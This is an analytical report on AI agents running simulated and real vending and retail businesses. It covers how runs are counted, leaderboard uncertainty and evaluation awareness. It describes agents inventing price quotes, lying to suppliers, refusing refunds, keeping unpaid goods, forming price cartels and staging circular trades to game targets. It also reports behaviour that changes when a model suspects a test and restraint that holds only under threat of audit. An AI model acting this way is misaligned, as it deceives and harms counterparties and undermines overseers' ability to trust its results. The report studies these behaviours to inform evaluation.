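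Published baselines often omit such conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of models that interpret images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Those requirements would suit business simulations equally well.

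The results should list every player's final balance, simulated days and working hours, and give the median, mean, standard deviation, worst score and number of bankruptcies. The agents' results should use the same statistics. Researchers who exclude a player should still publish that player's score and the reason for the exclusion. For example, including the one team that Long and colleagues excluded would raise their students' average cost to about $20,350.

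## How much can be concluded from a handful of runs?

Most agents in these simulations have had between three and six runs, while sixty players per group would be a reasonable sample of people. Three to six runs can be enough to separate a strong agent from a weak one, but they are usually too few to rank agents with similar averages or to estimate how often an agent would go bankrupt. Even a thousand runs could give misleading results if a model suits a particular simulation unusually well, or behaves differently because it recognises the test.

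### Four summaries of the same runs

The table shows three invented agents that each ran a vending machine for a simulated year, five times over.

| Agent | Final balances | Mean | Worst run | Bankrupt | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $9,000, $9,500, $10,000, $10,500, $11,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | 0 of 5 | $9,975 |
| One bad year | $20, $12,000, $12,400, $12,700, $12,880 | $10,000 | $20 | 0 of 5 | $3,447 |
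| Boom or bust | $0, $0, $1,000, $24,000, $25,000 | $10,000 | $0 | 2 of 5 | $0 |

The mean suits an owner of many machines, but it hides ruin because an agent that starts with $500 can lose little more than that, while a good run can gain thousands. Two very good years are enough to give the boom-or-bust agent the same mean as the steady one.

An agent's worst result depends on how many times it was run. If an agent fails badly in 5% of its runs, five runs will include at least one such failure 23% of the time, while 60 runs will include at least one 95% of the time. Worst runs are therefore comparable only between agents with the same number of runs. Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 six times each, one more than the usual five.

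An owner with a single machine will care most about how often the agent goes bankrupt, but five runs are too few to estimate this well. By the formula used for human players in the previous section, an agent that stays solvent in all five could still have a bankruptcy rate of up to 45%. The rate also doesn't count near misses, such as the year that ended with $20.

The geometric mean does reflect that year. It is the natural average for an owner who reinvests all the proceeds each year, because the returns then multiply. But a single balance of zero makes the whole mean zero, so an agent that fails once in five years gets the same score as one that always fails.

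In the first Vending-Bench, a model's average net worth and its number of successful runs could support different conclusions. Backlund and Petersson reported that Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572, more than its starting $500, although only one of its five runs succeeded. Its lowest result was $476, so even the successful run can't have finished above about $955. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was more than twice o3-mini's, but o3-mini increased its net worth in four of five runs and Sonnet in only three.

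### Why the same agent gets different results

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two runs soon diverge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes programming agents whose runs differed within the first few percent of the text they wrote. Each difference changed what the model read next, which led to further differences. In a vending business, an agent that happens to write to a different wholesaler in the first week may pay a different price all year. In the beer game, small inconsistencies grew in a similar way along the supply chain.

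The market also varies, but this seems to matter much less in AutoVend, the simulation with 20 machines. Shi, Li and colleagues wrote a fixed rule that restocks each site weekly, orders enough to reach a stock target and adjusts prices through small trials. They ran it with three different sets of random customer demand. They also ran five models three times each, all from the same random seed.

| Decision-maker | Average final assets (yuan) | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
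|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 11% |
| Fixed rule | 208,730 | 1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 46% |

The rule's results varied by about 1%, so most of the variation in the models' results probably came from their own decisions. Every GPT-6.1 Sol run beat the rule and none of the other 12 runs did, so one disastrous run can't explain the other models' low averages. A model can also be consistent without being skilled. Sonnet 5.5 was as consistent as GPT-6.1 Sol, relative to its average, but made less than a quarter of the profit from the same 40,000 yuan in starting capital.

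### Reading the leaderboard

Andon Labs publishes a ± figure with each average on its Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard. In September 2026 the top three were GPT-6 Astra with $15,515 ± 1,074, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 ± 2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 ± 1,181. Many agent tests publish no such figure. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential tests, including SWE-bench and WebArena, that reported scores without confidence intervals, and attributes this partly to the cost of running agents.

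The ± in results labeled "Average across 5 runs" could be a *standard deviation*, which describes how much single runs differ from one another, or a *standard error*, which describes how uncertain the average is. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so with five runs it is about 45% as large.

The ± values are more likely to be standard deviations than standard errors. Backlund and Petersson used standard deviations for the shaded bands in their 2025 charts, and the sizes of the ± values fit that reading slightly better. Among the top ten models, the median ± is 13.5% of the average. If that is a standard deviation, single runs vary about as much as most AutoVend runs do. If it is a standard error, single runs vary by about 30%, which is high but well below Kimi K3's figure.

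The choice affects the comparison at the top. The standard error of the gap between two models' averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Gap | Size | In standard errors, if ± is a standard deviation | In standard errors, if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5 | $4,333 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 over Claude Opus 4.7 | $245 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

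If the ± is a standard deviation, GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by 4.1 standard errors. With so few runs, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time, so Astra is almost certainly better in this simulation, by somewhere between $1,800 and $6,900 (the 95% confidence interval). If the ± is a standard error, the lead is 1.8 standard errors, and equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. The interval then runs from a $1,400 lead for Opus 5 to a $10,100 lead for Astra. GPT-6 Sol, a related model, averaged $14,428 over six runs, which makes it less likely that Astra came first by luck.

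On either reading, we can't tell which of the two Claude models is better. Even on the more precise one, Opus 4.7 could be better by about $2,400 or Opus 5 by about $2,800. Opus 5 took the record in August 2026, but these runs provide almost no evidence that it operates the machine better than Opus 4.7.

A record score is also likely to be an overestimate, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Suppose ten models are equally good and each average has a standard error of $560, which is typical of the top ten if the ± is a standard deviation. The highest of the ten averages would then exceed the true value by about $860 on average. A second set of runs, made after the ranking, would remove this bias. Epoch AI's listing doesn't provide one, because it takes its scores from Andon Labs' leaderboard.

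The bias is larger when researchers report only each model's best run, as in RetailBench. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. It also describes a change to an agent that seemed to raise its score on one task by 0.3. In repeated runs, the agent scored 0.8 every time, with or without the change.

### The price of settling a $1,000 difference

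A common formula gives the number of runs each model needs:

runs per model = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equally good models to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For both readings, the table uses the median ± among the top ten, which is about $1,260.

| If the ± is a | Standard deviation of single runs | Runs per model | Cost per model at $104 a run | Cost per model at $810 a run |
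|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $1,260 | 25 | $2,600 | $20,250 |
| Standard error | $2,820 | 125 | $13,000 | $101,250 |

The two prices are Andon Labs' figures for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, whose averages are $1,087 apart. Running each model 25 times would cost $22,850, and running each 125 times would cost $114,250. Running Astra 17 times and Sol, the cheaper model, 48 times would make the comparison as precise as 25 runs of each, for about $18,800. Andon Labs calculates the costs on its leaderboard from list prices, without the discount that providers give for text a model has recently processed, so the real bill may be lower.

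Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. Detecting the $245 gap between the two Claude models would take about 750 runs of each, even if the ± figure is a standard deviation. The same arithmetic applies to other agent tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

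Published improvements are often so small that a handful of runs may not be enough to identify them. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins reported in nine papers on agents that improve through repeated revision. The median margin was 3.4 percentage points, which takes 5 runs per method to identify on a spreadsheet test and 23 on Terminal-Bench. A margin of 1.2 points takes 33 runs per method on the spreadsheet test and 181 on Terminal-Bench.

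*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) traces recognition of this problem to work from 2018, which found that random variation made reported improvements in reinforcement learning hard to interpret. The paper's experiment used 52 identical runs of one programming task for each pairing it tested. Repeating a single task that many times is much more practical than repeating a simulated year.

Cheap models make it easier to repeat runs. Shi, Li and colleagues' figures imply that a 180-day AutoVend run cost about $240 in fees with GPT-6.1 Sol and about $3 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers also rank the models by profit per dollar of fees, where DeepSeek comes first with 31,010 yuan, compared with 1,117 for GPT-6.1 Sol. This ranking is useful to a researcher with a fixed budget for runs, but it could mislead the owner of the machines, because GPT-6.1 Sol earned about 175,000 yuan more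 than DeepSeek for about $240 (less than 2,000 yuan) in extra fees.

### What more runs would not fix

More runs make a simulation's results more precise, but they don't remove an advantage that one model has for reasons unrelated to business skill. In the original Vending-Bench, such an advantage could come from bargaining. GPT-4o played the wholesalers, so an agent's balance partly reflects how well its bargaining style worked on that model. If long, polite e-mails happened to win discounts from GPT-4o, an agent that wrote them would buy cheaply in every run, though human wholesalers might not respond the same way. Repeating the test with a different model as the wholesalers would show whether the ranking depends on this. E-Commerce Bench largely avoids the problem by setting its suppliers' prices with fixed rules.

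Agents in Vending-Bench also search the live internet for products and suppliers, so an agent tested in June may find different information from one tested in November. In AutoVend, all the models traded in one fixed version of the market, so the spread of their results shows how consistently they perform in that market, but not how they would do with other products and sites.

A model's score can also depend on the harness, as it did in MerchantBench, and on how the researcher accesses the model. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how access complicated tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Prompts that Anthropic's safeguards flagged never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead, and in Claude Code only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Researchers who used Anthropic's API got a refusal, and could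 either count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

A vending business probably triggers such safeguards rarely, but a Vending-Bench 2 run takes thousands of messages, so flagging even one in a thousand would affect several decisions. Repeating the run by the same route would reproduce the problem.

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data include material about the test. Andon Labs has published the system prompt for Vending-Bench 2 and a list of the difficulties it contains, and the 2025 paper explains how the original simulation calculates sales. Publishing the prompt gives no agent a direct advantage, since every agent reads it at the start of a run, but a model trained on it may recognise the test, and a developer could use it to build practice versions.

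The paper describes the form of the demand rules but doesn't give the numbers for each product. A model that had memorized the paper would have to estimate only the numbers, while other agents also have to work out the form from their own sales. Some of the rise in scores since 2025 could come from this advantage. Testing the same models again with different demand rules would give an idea of how much.

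### The model that remembered the paper

In November 2026 Andon Labs described a model that recalled the paper. According to 新智元's account, Claude Fable 5.2 identified its situation as a test and correctly recalled that the paper gave every product a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales.

Throughout the simulated year, Fable 5.2 responded to events as if they might be part of the test. It treated a supplier's closure as staged, customer complaints as exam questions, and the companies it traded with as possibly fake. It was partly right, because Andon Labs did build such events into the simulation.

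The same agent finished 12th, with $9,628, because of its small orders and weak bargaining, described earlier. Andon Labs attributes this result only partly to caution.

There is little evidence that Fable 5.2 would have earned far more if it had believed the business was real. Despite its suspicion, it earned 78% more than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which made $5,422. Remembering the demand model may also have raised its balance while suspicion lowered it, and the final figure shows only the combined effect.

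Fable 5.2's rank is also uncertain. If it had five runs with a typical standard deviation of $1,260, its true average could be anywhere from about $8,100 to $11,200. On the September leaderboard, that range would have covered second to seventh place.

Some caution is also sensible in a market with dishonest suppliers. An agent with $500 that spends $450 with an unknown wholesaler could lose nearly everything, so a small first order limits the possible loss. Once the wholesaler has delivered several times, fraud is less likely and small orders mostly cost money. Sorting the orders by how long the agent had dealt with each supplier would help to show whether Fable 5.2 was managing a risk or was simply overcautious.

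### Does recognising a test change what an agent does?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or acted upon, that it is being tested. It doesn't necessarily make an agent cautious. According to a slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Fable 5 cited the fact that its customers were simulated as a reason to skip a payment. That kind of awareness can raise the final balance.

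How often a model recognises tests is a separate question from how much this changes its behaviour. The blogger cheema (2026) makes this point about the related Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. When Anthropic studied the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about how, or how much, the choices changed.

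*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. In half of the conditions, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

Only the opening line differed, so it probably caused most of Fable 5.2's change. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "very, very paranoid", a description peralice later doubted. The task was also about cheating, so the result can't show whether suspicion makes an agent order fewer cans.

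The final balance in Vending-Bench 2 is a fair record of the money a model made in the simulation, but the model may have taken the simulation to be a test. If it would place larger orders with suppliers it believed were real, the balance is a weaker guide to its business ability. A model that was just as suspicious of real suppliers would be better represented by its balance, because the suspicion would be part of how it does business.

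Backlund and Petersson wrote in 2025 that the test would be saturated once models consistently understood and used the simulation's rules to reach a high net worth, with little variation between runs. They didn't distinguish between a model that infers the rules from its sales and one that has read them. This now matters because only the ability to infer the rules would help in a market that nobody has described.

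A disguised version of the simulation would help to separate these effects. It would use a new city, new company names, different products and a rewritten prompt, but keep the difficulty as similar as possible. Some difference in difficulty would remain, so the researchers should also run both versions with a model that shows no suspicion, and subtract any change in its balance from the change in the suspicious model's balance. If the ± on the leaderboard is a standard deviation, detecting an effect of $2,000 would take about 13 runs in each of the four conditions. If every run cost $476, as it does for Opus 5.5, the experiment would cost about $25,000.

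## Do agents earn more by behaving worse?

A final balance doesn't show how the agent treated its suppliers, customers and rivals. In 2026 Andon Labs documented agents that invented price quotes, refused refunds, kept goods they had not paid for and joined price cartels. Early that year, when Claude Opus 4.6 earned more than its competitors, TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that Claude had boosted its profits by bending the rules. Later results don't fit that explanation well, since GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026 and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

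### Telling a lie from a mistake

Models often misremember prices, so a wrong figure in an e-mail may be a mistake. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

This rule probably misses some lies. Once the harness has deleted the true price from the context window, an invented price counts as a lie only if the agent's reasoning shows that the agent made it up. Andon Labs also mostly publishes examples rather than rates, and an agent that writes more e-mails has more chances to lie in them.

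### Invented quotes, free goods and refused refunds

On day 200 of one solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid its previous distributor, reduced them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that the lower figures were what the distributor had charged. It quoted $0.95 for a can of Coca-Cola, which implies that it had paid about $1.20. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for only about three weeks.

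In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to sell at $1.00. Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. At six units a day, saving 35 cents a unit comes to $767 a year. The lie may have earned less, because the new supplier might have offered a discount anyway.

GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Claude Opus 5 told a supplier that an order contained the wrong items and that it had opened the box to check (Miranda, 2026, *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir*). The supplier sent 72 free units.

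Opus 5.5 refused customers' refund requests, and Grok 4.7 refused most of those it received. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies at the end of the year and put the savings at hundreds of dollars. Even $900 would be only 11% of its final balance of $8,017. Opus 4.6 may have gained more by lying to a supplier. It won a 40% price cut by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, although it also bought from others.

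A real shop that refuses refunds may lose customers. The demand formula published for the original Vending-Bench has no term for reputation, so unless Andon Labs has added one, refusing a refund does not reduce the agent's later sales. The simulation may therefore make this kind of misconduct look more profitable than it would be for a real shop.

### Price cartels in the Arena

Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Miranda reports that it also broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It promised Kimi K3 a pact for the whole year, secretly broke it after 12 days and admitted it a week later.

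One episode shows why such pacts are fragile. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, reports that all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14. If all the customers then went to the cheapest machine, GPT-5.6 Sol would earn 64 cents on every bottle instead of 65 cents on a third of them, almost three times as much. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the price, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify it.

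In an earlier set of five Arena games, only Claude Fable 5 started cartels. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34% under such an agreement. In Andon Labs' other internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages to rivals, but a larger share of its messages was about coordination as well.

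By September the newest models had stopped colluding. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, and GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either. All three still lied to suppliers, so a model can improve in one kind of conduct without improving in another.

### Conduct and scores compared

The table lists nine models for which both a solo score and a description of their conduct are available.

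| Model | Average balance, solo | Seen lying to suppliers | Price cartels in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | no | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | yes | no |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | yes | in all six games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | yes | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | yes | no |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | no | proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | yes | no |
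| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | no | no |

The six models that lied to suppliers averaged $10,723, and the three that didn't averaged $10,886. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, running from about $5,000 in favour of the honest models to about $4,600 in favour of the others. That interval assumes the nine models are independent, but all three honest ones come from OpenAI and four of the other six come from Anthropic. The comparison may therefore reflect differences between the two developers more than any effect of lying.

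Comparing models from one developer avoids that problem but raises others. GPT-6 Sol lied and earned less than GPT-6 Astra, but it is also much cheaper to run. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and both lied. Opus 5.5's refusal to collude can't explain the drop, because an agent running a machine alone has no rivals to collude with.

Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs found in Opus 4.8 none of the deception it had seen in Opus 4.7. Honesty can explain at most part of the difference in earnings, because Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty. It paid suppliers roughly twice what Opus 4.7 did, and some of that gap could come from not bluffing.

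The Arena results don't suggest that misconduct helps either. Fable 5 started every cartel in its games and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Blockchain News describes an April contest in which GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with cleaner tactics, though its account draws on posts by the head of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5. However, rank is a poor measure of what a cartel earns, because an agent could profit from starting one and still finish last.

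Testing more models would make it easier to detect a link between lying and earnings. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 models run the vending business for a simulated year, in collaboration with Andon Labs. With nine models, a correlation between lying and earnings would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.44 for 20 models. Even a strong correlation might arise because more capable models both lie more skilfully and manage stock better.

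A direct test would be to run one model with and without an instruction not to deceive anyone. Twenty-five runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect a $1,000 difference in earnings, by the more favourable estimate in the previous section. The 50 runs would cost about $5,200 with GPT-6 Sol, which lies and is cheap to run.

### CoffeeBench: six firms and one supply chain

*CoffeeBench*, by researchers at the AI company Sakana AI and the auditing firm KPMG AZSA, includes a direct test of this sort. AI agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers that trade coffee for 90 simulated days. Each firm starts with $7,000 in cash and some stock. The agents post goods for sale, make offers and send each other private messages. Green beans keep for 60 days and roasted beans for 21. A festival quadruples demand for two weeks, and one farm often delivers late or short without warning its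 customers.

The model under test runs one of the roasters, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The score is *net income*, which is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, running expenses and net interest. The simulation counts revenue when goods arrive, even if the buyer has up to 90 days to pay. At the end, it values unsold stock at its cost or the recent market price, whichever is lower.

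| Roaster run by | Net income | Revenue | Gross margin | Combined income of the two farmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $35,560 | 52% | $3,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $45,778 | 40% | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $37,276 | 24% | $10,400 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | $28,272 | 29% | $5,300 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $22,823 | 28% | $5,500 |
| Fixed rule | $3,163 | $20,735 | 34% | $4,500 |
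| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | $24,872 | 23% | $9,700 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $32,338 | 18% | $12,700 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $23,125 | 8% | $8,800 |
| Rule that does nothing | −$2,806 | $0 | – | $700 |

Each figure is an average of three runs. The top two models are too close to rank because the gap between them is smaller than its standard error. The harness also matters. Opus 5.5 averaged $12,194 with a different one, though those runs varied widely.

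Sonnet 5.5 bought cheaply without any misconduct that the researchers could find. Its offers averaged 15% below the farmers' asking prices, compared with 2–9% for the other models, and it paid about $4 a kilogram for green beans while the others paid $5 to $7. An agent can bargain hard, then, without inventing a rival quote. But all six firms together earned $44,000 when Sonnet 5.5 ran the roaster and $54,300 when GPT-6 Astra did, so Sonnet 5.5's score partly measures how much money it took from the farmers.

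In these runs no tested agent traded with the rival roaster or even sent it a message.

### Adding a target

*CoffeeBench* then gave both roasters a target and told them that they would lose their role if they missed it, that nothing else counted, and that the method was up to them. In 30-day games, one version required $20,000 of revenue and the other $8,000 of net income. No model had reached either figure in 30 days without a target, and the best had averaged $4,324 of net income.

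GPT-6 Astra ran the tested roaster. With the revenue target, it proposed on the first day that the two roasters sell each other the same 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, though consumers would pay at most $30. Each roaster would record $30,000 in revenue without gaining any coffee. Auditors call this a *circular trade*, and firms under pressure have used it to inflate their sales. Sonnet 5.5, running the rival roaster under the same target, refused, replying, "I do not want to take part in that, whatever the target."

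Inflating net income took a different trick, which worked only if the simulation skipped the final revaluation of stock. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. Each kilogram had cost about $7, so each firm recorded a profit of about $11,993. The kilogram it had bought stayed in its accounts as stock worth $12,000 and never appeared as an expense. One of the two later turned down real orders from retailers because filling them would have used up the expensive kilogram. The first Vending-Bench, which also valued unsold stock at the price paid, would have had the same weakness if its agents could have traded with each other.

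The table shows how many of three games included a circular trade at an inflated price.

| Rival roaster run by | Revenue target | Net-income target, no revaluation | Net-income target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revaluation made the trade unprofitable, because the $12,000 kilogram would lose nearly all its value on the last day. The two copies of GPT-6 Astra then tried to influence the valuation. They stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation would allow.

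These counts are small. Even if all nine games with Sonnet 5.5 as the rival are pooled, its true rate of accepting such a trade could be as high as 28%. The agents were also given the target together with a threat and a statement that nothing else mattered, so the experiment can't show which of the three changed their behaviour. Real accounting rules might not allow a firm to count such a sale as revenue, so the inflated figures show only what the agents attempted.

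Misconduct clearly helped GPT-6 Astra reach its revenue target. When it ran both roasters and made inflated trades, the tested roaster's revenue averaged $34,514. The inflated trades disappeared from all three games when one sentence was added to the instructions, either warning that an external auditor would review every transaction or stating that such trades were fraud and not permitted. Revenue then fell to about $17,300, below the target. The target that had rewarded misconduct now led the agents to sell real coffee below cost to try to reach it, and net income dropped from a gain of $187 to a loss of $2,065 with the warning and $3,896 with the prohibition.

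### Were the agents only playing a game?

The instructions may explain much of this conduct. BusinessDay reports that Opus 4.6 was told to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's work on Anthropic's safety reports, quotes an Arena prompt under which all but the most profitable agents would be shut down. An agent with those instructions could reasonably conclude that it was in a contest where bluffing was allowed, as in poker.

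The agents may also have believed that nobody could be hurt, as Fable 5's remark about its simulated customers suggests. Before Opus 4.8 raised its prices under a cartel agreement, it noted that the rules didn't forbid coordination. The agents' conduct in the simulation may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do in a real shop.

Other tests of deception can give a different impression. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, days before reports of the model's cartels appeared. Both findings can be true, because a model may be honest with the person it works for and still deceive a supplier to make that person money.

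There are two replies to the objection. First, businesses also give their agents narrow goals, such as a sales target or a lower purchasing bill, and may not think to list every tactic they would forbid. Second, an agent sees a supplier only as text in an e-mail, whether or not the supplier exists, so an agent willing to cheat anyone it considers fictional could cheat a real company by mistake.

Some of the agents' own reasoning also weakens the excuse that they were only in a simulation. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm.

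The added sentences in CoffeeBench suggest that the objection is partly right. GPT-6 Astra seems to have treated the absence of a rule as permission, and it stopped when given a rule. But the audit warning worked as well as the prohibition, so the risk of being caught could explain part of the change. Andon Labs saw similar reasoning in Opus 4.8, which once declined to collude because it was risky and "probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. An agent that behaves well only because it expects a penalty may stop doing so when it concludes that nobody is checking, and in the Arena the management never punished anyone.

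### Drift into misconduct, or a policy from the start?

An agent that begins honestly and later starts to cheat has drifted from its policy. But a test of coherence alone would give a perfect score to an agent that plans to cheat and does so from the first week, because its behavior is consistent with its plan.

Some cases look like drift. Miranda reports that Opus 5 rejected collusion on ethical grounds in the early rounds and then gave in. Fable 5 moved from condemning price-fixing to planning it within a single run. Losses may contribute to such changes. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) had agents run small businesses, many of which went bankrupt. They report that the pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the available ways to recover them are often harmful, such as activities on the dark web.

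Other cases look like policy. Opus 5.5 invented its $1.00 soda price on day 6, before a bad year could have lowered its standards. GPT-6 Astra proposed a circular trade on the first day. Grok 4.7's written rule about duplicate shipments could turn a single decision into a habit, because the agent would reread the rule whenever it consulted its notes.

Many published examples can't be confidently classified as either policy or drift. Opus 5.5's false price list dates from day 200 and one of Grok 4.7's invented quotes from day 303, but a late lie is evidence of drift only if the agent had earlier chances to lie and didn't. Andon Labs could check this by calculating the share of negotiations in which each agent lied, both at the start of the year and at the end. A steady share would suggest policy, and a rising one would suggest drift. The distinction matters for deployment because a trial lasting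 a few weeks could expose a dishonest policy but would miss an agent that starts cheating months later.

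## Do results in simulation carry over to real shops?

Agents have run real businesses since 2025, some for three days and others for months, and most of those businesses lost money. The agents showed some of the same weaknesses as in simulations, such as buying unsuitable stock and pricing it badly. They also had too few customers, and some customers talked them into giving goods away. Vending-Bench largely leaves out both of these problems.

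### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. The customers and goods were real, but staff from Andon Labs, who restocked the shop, also posed as the wholesalers without telling the agent.

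The shop lost money, and Anthropic traces the steepest drop to tungsten cubes. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, others followed, and the agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sold for $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out.

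Customers also talked the agent into discounts. When one of them questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March the agent reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when staff objected it sent several e-mails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after writing a note about an imaginary meeting with that team. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode. Gemini 2.0 Flash had recovered from its breakdown in simulation in a similar way, by writing a story about itself.

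For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, set reminders and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December 2025. It says one of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research the price and delivery time before making a customer an offer. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The model, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

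A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic thinks the two agents missed many of the same problems because they ran on the same model. A firm that wants one agent to check another might do better with a different model or a fixed rule.

People still had to protect the shop from its customers. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

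Other offices had similar experiences. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven machines with over $14,000 in combined sales and six different models. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened. One agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. The shop then owed him about $49,000 in goods, though he had paid nothing. The agent later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders from that sale. Elsewhere, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to approve every purchase.

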